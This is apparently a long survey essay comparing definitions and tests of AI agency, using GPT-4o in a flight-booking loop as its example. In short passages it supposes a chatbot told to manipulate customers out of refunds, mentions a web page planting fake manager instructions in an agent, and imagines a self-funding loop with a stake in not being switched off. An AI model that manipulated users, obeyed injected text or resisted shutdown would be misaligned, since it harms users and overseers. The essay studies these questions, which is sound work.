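Dias Ferreira (2026), in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, sets a more demanding test. A system needs five elements, each at least in part, and one that lacks any of them is not an agent, however capable it is:

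- perception: it takes in information about the situation
- intent: it holds commitments that last over time and direct its behaviour
- appraisal: it weighs what matters now, given its commitments and the situation
- constraint: it works within limits on what it may do
- feedback: it revises the other elements in the light of what happens

Dias Ferreira calls appraisal "affective-conative inference", from the psychological words for valuing and striving. The term describes a function and does not imply that software has feelings.

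Appraisal depends on the whole context, so the same event can be urgent one day and irrelevant the next. A rule, by contrast, applies whenever an event fits a category, such as an email containing the word "cancelled". Dias Ferreira imagines a personal assistant that receives a critical warning from a system at work, a burst of family messages about a school event, and an alert that its user hasn't moved for hours. The warning comes first. But if the family messages said that a child was on the way to hospital, they would come first, and a rule based on the type of message would get the order wrong.

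By these definitions, a stateless chatbot fails because it lacks appraisal. It has no commitments between calls to weigh a new event against, and it never determines whether a situation needs a response, because every call produces one. But GPT-4o can arguably take account of what matters within a single request. If the traveller mentioned that their mother was in hospital, it would probably suggest the earliest flight. That may be appraisal "in part", which is all the test requires, so the lack of lasting intent is a safer reason for failing bare GPT-4o.

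The flight loop probably passes. Dias Ferreira counts a coding agent that completes a task for a developer as an agent, and accepts that a system can meet the minimum even if it acts only when told. The loop keeps a commitment throughout the run, asks before paying, and responds to the airline's rejection. Its appraisal is modest. When the 9:40 sold out, GPT-4o's output favoured the 11:15 over the 6:15, which fits the traveller's dislike of early starts. If the developer had written code that always books the next departure, that step would have been a rule rather than an appraisal.

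Dias Ferreira wrote this theory mainly for always-present personal assistants and presented no experiments. Complete agency, as the paper defines it, includes deciding without a prompt whether anything needs doing, which none of the three GPT-4o configurations does.

### The verdicts

The verdicts below are for the version of the flight loop that requests approval before paying the $60. For the two editions of the Index, they cover only the agency criteria.

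| Test | Bare GPT-4o | ChatGPT with GPT-4o | GPT-4o in the flight loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 Index | Fail: it is a language model by itself | Fail: it can't have more agency than itself | Pass: it changes the booking directly |
| 2025 Index | Fail: it has no tools to choose from | Fail: it has no write access | Narrow pass: it makes three tool calls, and one changes the booking |
| Bent | Fail: it maps one input to one output | Fail: it makes no lasting change to its environment | Pass: it makes a lasting change, adapts its steps and updates its record |
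| Bommarito and colleagues, minimal agency | Fail: it lacks action | Fail: it lacks action, unless a search counts | Pass: it has a goal, perception and action |
| Bommarito and colleagues, agentic system | Fail: it lacks action | Fail: it lacks action, unless a search counts | Pass: it also repeats, adapts and stops |
| Dias Ferreira | Fail: it has no lasting commitments to appraise events against | Doubtful: custom instructions are a weak form of commitment | Probable pass: it weighs flights against the traveller's preferences |

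Bare GPT-4o fails all the tests, and the flight loop passes, or probably passes, each of them. This agreement is less impressive than it looks because both editions of the Index and Bent's requirements draw on Chan and colleagues, so they were always likely to favour systems that affect the world directly.

Bent quotes the computer scientist Andrew Ng, who said that a model prompted once is clearly not an agent, while a system that plans, uses tools and carries out many steps clearly is. ChatGPT with GPT-4o falls in the "gray zone" Ng saw between them. Whether it passes the tests depends on what counts as an action or as state, which the tests don't fully specify.

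### Does changing a reader's mind count as an action?

Suppose a reply from bare GPT-4o persuades the traveller to stay the weekend and cancel the Friday trip. *Autonomous Intelligent Cyber-defense Agent (AICA) Reference Architecture. Release 2.0* (2018), a design for software that defends computers against enemy malware, would count that reply as an action. Its definition of an action includes "a communication to a human or another agent", and it treats the people who communicate with the software as part of the environment.

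Bent intends the impact requirement to exclude basic chatbots, but its wording doesn't quite do so. The change has to be persistent and observable, and a cancelled trip is both. The main difference between the chatbot and the flight loop is that a person made a decision between the chatbot's output and the change. Casper and colleagues use this distinction when they discuss harm. A chatbot often causes harm when users act on its output, for instance by running malicious code it wrote, whereas an agentic system can hack a website directly.

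If changing someone's mind is enough to count as acting, a printed timetable acts too. GPT-4o writes for a particular reader, unlike a timetable, but that is a difference in how the text was produced. A more useful difference is whether the system can receive evidence of whether its message worked. Bare GPT-4o can't, because the process ends with its reply. ChatGPT with GPT-4o receives the traveller's answer and can try another argument.

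An airline could instruct a chatbot to talk customers out of refunds. The chatbot would have an objective, see each customer's response and adjust to it. It would save the airline money whenever a customer gave up, even though the customers made their own decisions. Under a test that requires direct impact, a single reply should not count as an action, but a sustained attempt to persuade is much closer to one. A test that ignores such attempts will miss some harmful systems.

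### Does conversation history count as state?

GPT-4o alone clearly has no state, but ChatGPT has its conversation history. That history can count as state, because *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent systems, allows an agent to update "internal or external state". The network inside ChatGPT is still stateless, but that is irrelevant when the product is being classified.

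It is less clear that a transcript represents the environment, as Bent requires. If the airline moves the Thursday flight to Wednesday, the transcript still lists it on Thursday until the user mentions the change or a search finds it. But a human travel agent's notes go out of date in the same way, and we wouldn't conclude that the travel agent has no representation of the situation. It seems enough that new information updates the record and that the record affects what the system does next. ChatGPT's history meets both conditions within a conversation.

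Bent also requires the state to persist "between interactions", but doesn't say how long an interaction is. ChatGPT passes if each message is an interaction, but if each conversation is one, only the custom instructions persist, and the user wrote those. Bent's examples suggest that the requirement is easy to meet, since a smart-home system that maintains a temperature setting and remembers recent preferences qualifies for the first level of memory. If so, conversation history counts as state, and lack of impact is the clearest reason ChatGPT with GPT-4o fails Bent's test.

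ARC avoids the problem in its risk scores by using three grades: no memory, memory within a session, and long-term memory. These grades are more useful to an airline than a yes or no, because a system that keeps a passport number for a year creates different risks from one that keeps it only until the chat ends.

### Does a web search count as acting?

When ChatGPT looks up an airline's change fee, the model's output triggers a request to another computer, and the result influences the reply. IEEE's *Agentic AI* describes an agentic system as running a loop in which the model's output becomes an action, the action changes something outside the system, and the result returns as input. A search completes the first and last steps but changes almost nothing outside the system, since the airline's fares and bookings stay the same. Staufer and colleagues accordingly describe ChatGPT's web search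 as mainly retrieval and summarisation.

The case for counting a search is strongest when one search leads to another. If the first result gives an outdated fee and ChatGPT searches again in different words, it has changed its behaviour because of what it observed. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* uses this kind of closed loop to separate agents from single model calls and static retrieval. Willison defines an agent as a language model that runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal. A reader of his simonw newsletter thought this as good a definition as any but objected that it seems to include modern chatbots.

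Tests that list perception and action separately, as Bommarito and colleagues' does, work better if they count a search as perception. Otherwise any system that can choose what to look at would have both properties, and the action requirement would exclude very little. Counting a search as perception also fits the 2025 Index. Staufer and colleagues place ChatGPT's deep research mode at autonomy levels 3 to 5, but a product that offered only that mode would still fail the Index's test because it lacks write access.

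Search can do harm even if it is treated as perception. A query can pass the traveller's booking reference to another company, and opening a link can sometimes confirm a subscription or an order. ARC sensibly scores the ways data can leave a system separately from the system's authority to act.

### Arbitrary cut-offs

The 2025 Index requires at least three tool calls, and the flight loop makes exactly three when nothing goes wrong: find the booking, search for flights, and change the booking. A developer who followed OpenAI's advice on merging functions could combine the first two, leaving two calls. The loop would still move the traveller's flight and spend the $60, but if it could do nothing else, it would no longer meet the criterion. It is also unclear whether the third call counts as autonomous if the traveller has to approve the payment first.

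The word "reliably" causes a different problem, because Staufer and colleagues give no figure for how often a system has to succeed. A person needs about five minutes to change a flight, and the curve that Kwa and colleagues fitted for GPT-4o implies about a 63% chance of success on a task of that length. This is only a rough guide, since their tasks were mostly in software. The requirement also makes a test of agency depend partly on competence, so the same scaffold might fail with GPT-4o and pass with a newer model.

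The usual reply to such complaints is that a practical cutoff doesn't have to match a natural boundary. A voting age, for example, has to be some number, even though people don't suddenly gain good judgment on that birthday. Staufer and colleagues wanted to record 45 facts about each system, which they could do for 30 systems but not for hundreds. They studied ambiguous cases in full before deciding, and they still accept corrections. Requiring two tool calls or four would probably have changed the list slightly and left the main findings much the same.

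A cut-off is harmless when nothing important depends on exactly where it is. The arguments in *Formal approaches to a definition of agents*, for example, would still work if only humans counted as agents. A cut-off can also be strict for a good reason. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) calls its definition "deliberately restrictive". An agent must generate its course of action while it runs, in pursuit of a goal, so a robot that follows a predefined path doesn't qualify. The flight loop would pass this test, unlike a hard-coded booking program. The paper is about how computers should control what software may do for a particular goal, and a robot on a fixed path hardly needs such controls.

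Bent considers the objection that strict boundaries could stifle creativity and exclude valuable research. In reply, Bent offers the requirements as a tool for researchers to adopt if they find it useful. This is a reasonable defence of a voluntary standard but would not be enough for a binding one, because Bent also accepts that small implementation details can make one system pass and a similar one fail.

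The reply about practical lines fails when someone uses a line for a purpose it wasn't drawn for. Suppose an airline bans only the products in the AI Agent Index from its booking software. It would allow the flight loop, because the loop is too narrow to be listed, but ban ChatGPT even for answering questions.

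## Testing whether a model pursues goals

To apply Bent's requirement of goal-directed behaviour "beyond simple pattern matching", we need an observation that could confirm such behaviour, and several groups of researchers have tried to supply one. Most of them start from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, in which an observer treats a system as if it had beliefs and desires, works out what a rational agent with them would do, and checks whether the system does it. If this predicts the system's behaviour better than other descriptions do, the observer is justified in calling the system an agent.

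The main alternative is the physical stance, which predicts behaviour from what a thing consists of and the laws of physics. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) compares the two stances using three of Dennett's examples. Newton's laws do better for a falling stone, because supposing that it "wants" to reach the ground doesn't explain why it follows a parabola. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "if the room is too cold, start heating" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple. For a Go program such as AlphaGo, the mechanical description is an enormous list of numbers, while "it wants to win" is short and easy to use.

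GPT-4o in the flight loop is more like AlphaGo than the stone, because we can predict its next tool call from the traveller's goal, but nobody could work it out by hand from the network's parameters. Bare GPT-4o is a less clear case, because we can predict roughly what a reply will contain either by assuming that it is trying to help or by assuming that it writes what usually follows such a request.

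### Comparing agents with devices

Orseau and colleagues turned the choice of stance into a calculation. They describe a "device" by a rule that maps inputs to outputs, and an "agent" by the goal it pursues. If the observer starts with even odds, Bayes' rule gives:

P(agent | behaviour) = A / (A + D)

A is the probability of the observed behaviour averaged over all the agent descriptions, and D is the same average over the device descriptions.

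They tried this on a triangle that moves around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. A device chooses each move from its last move and whatever is in front of it, which allows about 10¹⁴ different fixed rules. An agent heads for one of the balloons and sometimes makes mistakes. When the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon, the negative logarithm of the probability was 11.31 for agents and 18.16 for devices, so:

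P(agent | behaviour) = e^(−11.31) / (e^(−11.31) + e^(−18.16)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−6.85)) ≈ 0.999

When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the figures were 37.48 and 18.01, which makes it almost certainly a device. A triangle could be inefficient and still be classified as an agent, as was one that took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon when 36 would have been enough.

The result also depends on which goals the observer considers. On one path, the triangle changed its target halfway. With an allowance for changes of goal, the agent figure was 30.30 against 64.49 for devices, so the path counted as an agent's. Without it, the agent figure rose to 92.14, and the same path would have counted as a device's. Orseau and colleagues accept this dependence and call the probability subjective. The dependence would be a serious problem for GPT-4o, because somebody would have to write the list of possible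 goals. If the list included "continue the text plausibly", almost everything GPT-4o produces would fit.

### Would the system adapt?

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) define agents as systems that would adapt their policy, or way of choosing actions, if their actions influenced the world differently. They don't count a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe as an agent, because it would stay the same if the pipe were wider. They use this example to criticise tests that consider only what a system actually does, since the rock looks as if it were trying to stop the water.

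Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It chooses left or right, but the floor is icy, so it ends up where it chose with probability p = 0.75 and slips the other way otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9 and on the left otherwise. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is:

pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) = 0.675 + 0.025 = 0.70

Choosing left gives 0.30. If an experimenter instead usually puts the cheese on the left, so that q = 0.1, the two chances swap. A mouse that learns about the change, for instance over repeated trials, is an agent by this test if it starts going left, but not if it keeps going right.

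In general, let m be a fact about how actions lead to outcomes, such as p or q, and let π be the system's policy. The system responds to m if, with everything else fixed, there are two values for which:

P(π | do(m = m₁)) ≠ P(π | do(m = m₂))

The "do" means that the experimenter sets the value rather than just observing it. The response also has to disappear when the system's action no longer affects anything. If the experimenter will put the mouse in a random square whatever it chooses, moving the cheese should not change its choice. A similar check separates ends from means. If the mouse's position didn't affect whether it got cheese, the mouse would stop responding to the ice, which shows that it cared about its position only as a way to get cheese.

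The thermostat fails this test, although Franklin and Graesser count it as an agent. If someone rewires the heater to cool the room, the thermostat will still switch it on when the room is cold. But designers who knew about the rewiring would have built a different thermostat, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with its design process as an agent. Similarly, they count the reinforcement learning training process as an agent, but generally not the policy it produces, because the policy is frozen after training.

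The test is harder to run on a real system. In a comment on zac_kenton's 2022 forum post *Discovering Agents*, Ryan Carey wrote that the idea works well on models that neatly separate ordinary variables, such as the mouse's position, from the mechanisms that connect them. But MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) point out in *Measuring Goal-Directedness* that somebody has to make that separation by hand. For a language model, the result can depend on how the separation is made.

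### From next-token prediction to human feedback

In pretraining, the first and longest stage of a language model's training, the model learns to predict existing text. Suppose the text is "The flight leaves on Friday" and the model gives "Friday" a probability of 0.2. Its penalty is −ln 0.2, or about 1.61. The training software then adjusts the model's parameters. If this raises the probability to 0.5, the penalty falls to about 0.69.

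The text continues with "Friday" whatever the model predicts, so the prediction affects only the penalty. If the developers reversed the scoring and rewarded bad predictions, the same procedure would produce a very different model. The training process therefore passes the causal test, with accurate prediction as its goal. But it doesn't adapt to any effect on readers, because nobody reads the predictions. If travellers began cancelling their trips whenever they saw the word "Friday", training on the same text would still produce the same model.

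The answer changes when developers train the model on human feedback. People compare or rate whole replies, and training makes replies like the ones they preferred more likely. If the raters started to prefer replies that recommend the earliest flight, training would produce a model that recommends early flights more often. The training process therefore adapts to how text influences people, and its goal is their approval. When developers reward a model for completing tasks with tools, the process adapts to what the tool calls do.

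The finished model is still not an agent under the strict version of the test, because its parameters no longer change. *Think carefully before calling RL policies "agents"*, a forum post about reinforcement learning (RL), also warns against assuming that RL produces agents. A policy's current behaviour often affects its later training data, but the post calls this "not strong evidence" that the training will produce an agent.

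However, a model with fixed parameters can still respond to what is in its prompt. Suppose the developer of the flight loop swaps two functions, so that "change booking" cancels the flight and "cancel booking" changes it, and explains this in the function list. GPT-4o would probably return a call to "cancel booking" to change the traveller's flight. It has adapted if its policy is the way it handles this traveller's request, but not if its policy is the whole mapping from inputs to outputs, because only the input is different.

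The looser reading is reasonable because we apply it to people. Kenton and colleagues classify humans as agents partly because we would usually change our behaviour if somebody told us that our actions had different consequences. *Agency from a causal perspective* says that adaptation comes in degrees. It places language models at the level Dennett called "Gregorian", which is for agents that learn from others, because people can teach them things in a prompt. On this reading even bare GPT-4o might pass, since the test is whether a choice depends on its consequences, regardless of who carries it out.

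A developer could check this with control runs, adding a note to the function list that the airline ignores both functions. If GPT-4o's choice still followed the swap, the model would probably be responding to the wording and not to the consequences.

### Putting a number on goal-directedness

MacDermott and colleagues wanted a score instead of a yes or no. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), asks how much better one can predict a system's choices by assuming that it pursues a certain goal than by guessing at random. For a single choice among n actions:

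MEG = max over β of E[ln π_β(a) − ln(1/n)]

Here π_β is the behaviour expected of something that pursues the goal with rationality β. It gives each action a probability proportional to e^(β × expected utility). E is the average over the system's actual choices.

Suppose a mouse knows where the cheese is and goes towards it 80% of the time. Getting the cheese is worth +1 and missing it −1. The best fit is β = ln 2, which predicts a move towards the cheese with probability 2 / (2 + 0.5) = 0.8. The average logarithm of the predicted probabilities is then 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2, or about −0.50. Random guessing gives ln 0.5, or about −0.69. The score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two actions, and one that moves at random scores zero.

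(A mouse that *avoids* the cheese 80% of the time also scores 0.19. The measure is about whether the cheese explains the behaviour, in either direction.)

MacDermott and colleagues prove that a system always scores zero for goal-directedness towards an outcome it can't affect. If nobody acts on its reply, bare GPT-4o therefore scores zero for the date of the traveller's flight, however sensible the reply is. The same model in the flight loop can score above zero. MacDermott and colleagues also warn against measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards its own text. If the list of possible goals is flexible enough, any system that always responds the same way to the same input gets the maximum score for its own outputs, because one possible goal is to produce exactly those outputs.

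"Measuring Goal-Directedness" tested maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) only on small grid worlds. As a policy became more random, its score fell towards zero. The score for reaching a target area also fell when the area was larger, since success at an easy task is weaker evidence that a system is pursuing a goal. Researchers can compute the score only if they can run many different policies in the same environment, and it may take too much computation for large systems.

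*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) criticises this definition on conceptual and technical grounds, and concludes that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. It recommends studying how goal-directed behaviour emerges in simulations of many interacting systems. MacDermott and colleagues concede that the score depends heavily on which variables the researcher picks, and that a low score doesn't prove that a system has no goals. But the measure isn't arbitrary, because two researchers who both pick the date of the flight as the variable, and agree on the possible actions and the value of each date, will get the same score from the same behaviour.

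### GPT-4o and the block towers

A system can fail at a task because it isn't really pursuing the goal or because it lacks the skill. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to separate these by comparing a model's results with what its own abilities should allow:

GD = (R − R₀) / (R_c − R₀)

R is the model's average result, R₀ is the average result of acting at random, and R_c is the average result it would get by making full use of its abilities. Suppose the task is to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. Random pairs average 15 cm, the model's measuring skills should allow an average of 17 cm, and it actually averages 16.5 cm. Its goal-directedness is then (16.5 − 15) / (17 − 15) = 0.75. A model with weak abilities can still score 1 if it makes full use of them.

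The researchers tested eight models, including the November 2024 snapshot of GPT-4o, in a text simulation with three to five blocks. Each model output one action at a time, such as measuring or stacking a block, and the software returned the result. GPT-4o was therefore running in a very simple agent loop. Each measurement had a random error of about 10%, but there was no limit on how many measurements a model could take.

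There were four main tasks:

- Information gathering: find the two tallest blocks by measuring, and stack them.
- Cognitive effort: divide blocks of known height into two towers of nearly equal height.
- Plan and execute: work out the same division and build the towers, while the software replaces 20% of actions with random ones and sometimes inserts irrelevant text from Wikipedia.
- Combined: do all of this without knowing the heights in advance.

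To estimate R_c, the researchers tested each model separately on the parts of each task, such as estimating one block's height or building a specified tower. They then simulated how well a model with those skills should do on the whole task.

GPT-4o built towers almost perfectly when told what to build. But when it also had to plan the towers, it did no better than the other models, so it got a lower goal-directedness score on that task. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored highest overall. No model was fully goal-directed on the information-gathering or combined tasks. Every model measured each block fewer times when finding its height was only one step in a larger task. In one transcript, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and went ahead without them.

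The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which suggests that the score reflects something stable about each model. Encouraging Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its results, but they stayed well below what its abilities allowed.

A low score can have explanations other than the model not trying. Everitt and colleagues point out that developers may have trained the models to keep their outputs short and finish quickly, which could conflict with careful measuring. GPT-4o could then have been pursuing two goals, only one of which the test measured. The method also assumes that the model understands how the parts of a task fit together. The logs mostly support this assumption, but the researchers had to add a hint that a first idea might not be the best one.

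GPT-4o in a loop pursues a goal, but with somewhat less than full effort. It can still count as an agent under any definition that allows degrees of goal-directedness. Leaving a job half done doesn't disqualify a person as an agent either.

### Looking inside a model

All these tests rely on behaviour. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, also looked at what happens inside the network. This requires access to a model's parameters, which OpenAI hasn't published for GPT-4o, so they used GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model that anyone can download.

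The model had to reach a goal square on a grid, one step at a time, with the whole map in its prompt. The grids measured from 7 × 7 to 15 × 15 squares and ranged from open floors to mazes. Every move was on a shortest path on open floors, compared with 66.6% of moves in the densest mazes. The model's performance did not change significantly when the researchers rotated or mirrored a grid, or swapped the start and the goal, so it wasn't just relying on habits such as moving right.

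Some grids had a locked door between the model and the goal. The model fetched the key, opened the door and reached the goal every time. When the researchers removed the door but left the key, the model still picked up the now useless key in 17% of runs, and three-quarters of its wrong moves were towards the key. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games, and that this association competed with the goal in the prompt.

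They then trained small networks, called probes, to reconstruct the map from the model's internal activity. The best probes identified about 70% of squares correctly and usually placed the goal within two squares of its true position. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the reconstructed one. These errors look more like the result of an inaccurate internal map than of having no goal. But there are only four possible moves, and several can be equally good, so some of the matches must be coincidences.

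Probes could also predict the model's next move with 41.5% accuracy before the model wrote out its reasoning and 66.5% afterwards, compared with 25% for random guessing.

A probe can find information that the model never uses, so a probe alone can't show that an internal goal causes the model's choices. When the researchers altered the internal activity to change where the model represented the goal or itself, its choices changed only if they altered every layer at once, at particular points in the text. They describe the causal link as an open problem. They have good evidence that the model's behaviour is goal-directed, but less evidence that an internal goal produces it.

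### A proposal to measure agency directly

Boddy and Joseph (2025), in *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, argue that most benchmarks mix up agency with intelligence. They propose measuring three properties that are meant to be independent of how clever a system is:

- preference rigidity: how consistently it keeps the same preferences and patterns of decision across tasks
- independent operation: how far it can proceed by making reasonable assumptions, without repeatedly asking a person
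- goal persistence: how far it keeps pursuing a goal despite obstacles, by changing its approach

In the flight loop, booking the 11:15 flight after the 9:40 sells out would show goal persistence, and choosing it without asking would show independent operation. GPT-4o's outputs would show preference rigidity if they favoured the cheapest flight for every traveller, including those who had said price didn't matter.

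Boddy and Joseph want to read these properties from a model's internal activity and adjust them with "agency sliders". A probe would find a direction v in the network's activity that corresponds to, say, goal persistence. The software would then shift the activity h at selected layers while the model runs:

h ← h + αv

The size of α would depend on where the user sets the slider, between −1 and 1. In the study that inspired this method, researchers used probes to identify and change what a chatbot's network represented about its user, such as age and education. Boddy and Joseph have not tested the method on agency, and they write that it needs empirical validation.

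This may not be easy. Arghal and colleagues could read the goal's position from single layers, but changing single layers didn't change what the model did. A measure of goal pursuit may also depend on intelligence, because adapting to an obstacle takes skill. METR found that models older than GPT-4o tended to repeat a failed command. This is a kind of persistence, but it doesn't meet the definition, and a more intelligent model would score higher without being more goal-directed.

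### A simulated agent

The most common argument that GPT-4o has no goals is that it only simulates someone who does. The pseudonymous writer janus popularized this view in the essay *Simulators*. A language model learns from text by people with all kinds of aims, so it can continue a text as a careful travel agent, a con artist or a confused tourist. On this view, the goals belong to the character and change with the prompt, even though the network stays the same. The computer scientist Boaz Barak uses the related image of an "intelligence forklift", because a forklift supplies strength but its driver decides what to lift.

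A model that simulates an agent can behave differently from one that is an agent. For example, a chess network trained to imitate grandmasters and one trained to win will usually play alike, and both will seem to be trying to win. But in a position where grandmasters tend to blunder, the imitator will blunder too. A model that has only learned to predict text is like the imitator. Training on human feedback makes the model much more likely to simulate one character, the helpful assistant, than any other, and rewarding successful outcomes makes it more like the network trained to win.

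In the AXRP podcast interview *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit* (2024), the researcher Jan Kulveit says that the simulator view partly motivated a paper that calls language models "atypical" agents. The paper compares them with living things under active inference, a neuroscience theory that tries to explain agency in general. This is a middle position, because a system can be both a simulator and an agent.

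The forklift comparison fits bare GPT-4o well, because the traveller supplies the aim and decides what to do with the answer. It fits the flight loop much less well, because a forklift that could empty a lorry after one instruction, and find another route when blocked, would be a robot.

The usual reply to the simulator argument is that a model has the agency that matters if it reliably produces goal-directed behaviour. If GPT-4o simulates a travel agent and the scaffold connects it to a real booking system, the traveller's flight really changes and the $60 is really spent. This reply is enough for an airline deciding what to allow into its software.

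It is less convincing as a guide to how the system will behave in new situations, and much depends on the word "reliably". A simulated character may drop its goal when the text around it changes, for example if a web page that the loop reads contains instructions from a supposed airline manager. GPT-OSS-20B's detours to useless keys look like a similar weakness, since the text of the prompt seems to have set off an association that had nothing to do with the task. So the simulator view can be right about why a system behaves as it does and still be a bad reason to treat the flight loop as harmless. (Whether a goal counts as the system's own if a user typed it is a separate, philosophical question.)

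### When people see an agent

Many people who talk to a chatbot treat it as someone with intentions. For instance, users objected to GPT-4o's removal from ChatGPT partly because they liked its warmth. The intentional stance defines agents by how observers explain their behavior, so one could take it to mean that treating GPT-4o this way is enough to make it an agent.

But the intentional stance is justified only if it helps predict what the system does. Someone who believes that a printer jams out of spite is taking the stance, but it won't help them predict the next jam. People can also make the opposite mistake and fail to take the stance when it would help. A traveller who thinks of the flight loop as an online form will expect an error message when the 9:40 sells out, and will be surprised to get a ticket for the 11:15.

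People's impressions of agency also depend on things that don't affect these tests. A developer could give the flight loop a friendly voice, or have it report only booking codes. Travellers would probably see the friendly version as more of an agent, but both versions would make the same tool calls and get the same result on Kenton and colleagues' test.

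## Checking GPT-4o against philosophers' conditions for agency

A behavioural test can show that the flight loop pursues a Friday flight, but the traveller typed that goal, and the test can't show whether it is the loop's own. *Comparative Perspectives on Agency*, a conference report (Facal, 2026), describes a tension between AI researchers, who often use the word "agent" without presupposing subjectivity or robust moral responsibility, and philosophers, who usually want more. *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models* (van Lier and Muñoz-Gil, 2024) points out that an electric door and a person both interact with their surroundings, but only the person seems to have a real say in how they do so.

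### Beliefs, desires and intentions

On the standard philosophical account, which owes most to Donald Davidson, an event is an action if the agent's beliefs and desires cause it, usually through an intention. For example, a traveller who wants to be home on Friday and believes that the 9:40 goes there forms an intention to book it, and then does. *Transforming Agency* (Barandiaran and Almendros, 2024) contrasts reaching for a bike, which is an action, with the wind pushing someone towards it, which is only an event.

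The beliefs and desires also have to cause the event in the right way. Suppose a traveller wants to miss a flight, and the desire makes them so nervous that they drop their passport down a drain. The desire causes them to miss the flight, but they don't miss it on purpose.

To act in this sense, GPT-4o would need a state that works as a belief by representing how things are, changing with evidence and helping to produce choices. It would also need a second state that favours some outcomes over others, and it would have to stay committed to a plan until it finished or reconsidered it.

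Philosophers who define mental states by their function find it hard to deny that a language model has them. Barandiaran and Almendros reject this view but set out the case for it. Someone who reads that it will rain, and knows what umbrellas are for, takes an umbrella. A language model can draw the same inference from the same text. It can't pick up the umbrella, but it can tell a person to take one, and on this view it makes no difference that the inference affects the world through someone else.

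By this reasoning, bare GPT-4o has something like beliefs for the length of one reply. The case is stronger for the flight loop. After the airline rejected the 9:40 flight, the next tool call fitted both the rejection and the traveller's dislike of early starts. The record also carried the plan from one call to the next, which is much of what an intention does.

Perrier and Bennett (2025), in *Position*, reply that these systems have no mental states in any traditional sense, and that we infer what looks like a state of mind from their accumulated outputs. That is probably too strong, since Arghal and colleagues trained probes that found a rough map inside another OpenAI model. But changing the map rarely changed the model's moves, and the standard account requires the inner state to *cause* the action. Outsiders can't run the same experiment on GPT-4o because they don't have its parameters.

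The standard account may also be too strict. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil object to the philosopher Swanepoel's version because it would exclude most animals along with all software.

### Three conditions taken from living things

Barandiaran and Almendros start from an idea that many definitions of agency share, which is that an agent does things by itself and is guided by goals or norms. They adopt three conditions from earlier work by Barandiaran and colleagues, and treat them as jointly necessary and sufficient:

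- individuality: the system produces itself, or at least sustains itself, and so separates itself from its surroundings
- normativity: what is good or bad for the system follows from what it needs in order to continue
- interactional asymmetry: the system is the source of its interaction with the environment

The model case is a bacterium that swims towards sugar. Its metabolism makes the bacterium's parts, including its membrane. Whatever anyone thinks, sugar is good for the bacterium, because it would break down without food, and poison is bad for it. It also does the swimming itself, whereas when a nurse gives a hospital patient exactly what they need, the nurse is the one acting.

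Bare GPT-4o fails the individuality condition. OpenAI built it and keeps its servers running, and none of its outputs help it keep existing. It is also unclear whether the individual would be the input passing through the network, the network's fixed operations, or the hardware, which works the same way whatever it computes. The flight loop does slightly better, because its activity changes its record and the record changes what it does next. But the record doesn't keep the loop running. The loop stops if the developer stops paying for the server, no matter how many flights it has moved.

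The argument about norms is that developers chose the error that training reduces, and that nothing bad happens to the model when a reply is wrong. Barandiaran and Almendros add that a language model can often find a mistake in its earlier output when asked, but never does so unprompted. This evidence is weaker than they suggest, because GPT-4o recovered from some of its own mistakes in METR's scaffold, where the only prompt was the result of a failed command. Their main point doesn't depend on it, though. The flight loop applied the traveller's standard when it responded to the sold-out flight, and it loses nothing if the traveller is stranded until Saturday.

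Barandiaran and Almendros consider only one of the three conditions, interactional asymmetry, to be partly met. They compare a bare model to the hero of the film *Memento*, who can't form new memories and leaves himself notes and photographs so that he can carry out his plans. Engineers similarly give language models external memory, planning prompts, prompts to check earlier output, tools, and other models to work with. In the flight loop, the traveller writes one sentence and the system chooses the order of the several steps that follow, so more of the interaction originates in the system. Barandiaran and Almendros still don't count such systems as genuine agents, because the other two conditions remain unmet. They prefer the term "interlocutor automaton", meaning a machine that can hold up its side of a conversation.

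The main question is whether agency requires self-maintenance. The requirement explains how anything can matter to an agent, whereas a thermostat's temperature setting does not. But it can also separate systems that behave identically. A second flight-booking loop could earn a commission on each booking and use the money to rent its own servers. It would come closer to individuality and to having its own norms, yet it might handle the Friday flight exactly as the first loop does. An airline should still care about the difference, because the second loop would have something to lose if somebody switched it off.

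### What is up to the system

Van Lier's *Understanding Large Language Models through the Lens of Artificial Agency* starts from the philosopher Helen Steward's idea that agents are entities that things can be "up to". An animal has to eat, but it settles when to eat, which way to go and how fast. More advanced agents may also settle more of *what* they do.

Van Lier describes this kind of autonomy with a phrase from Edmund Husserl, "indeterminate determinability". Someone who knows a friend well can predict the range of things the friend might do, but not exactly what the friend will do. The range depends on the kind of agent, its personal history and its environment.

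GPT-4o seems to fit the phrase, because probabilities make its output partly predictable and sampling makes it partly unpredictable. Van Lier notes the resemblance and leaves the question open. The resemblance shouldn't count for much, because when a random draw decides between two words, the choice isn't up to the model. Developers can also turn off most of the randomness with a setting, and it would be strange if agency depended on that setting.

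A more useful question from the same paper is whether a model can choose not to respond. Bare GPT-4o can refuse a request, but the refusal is itself a response, and it can't decline to run. The flight loop had more choice, because the traveller named no departure time, the developer wrote no rule for choosing one, and the airline would sell either the 6:15 or the 11:15. In Steward's minimal sense, it was up to the loop how to get the traveller onto a Friday flight, but not whether to do so.

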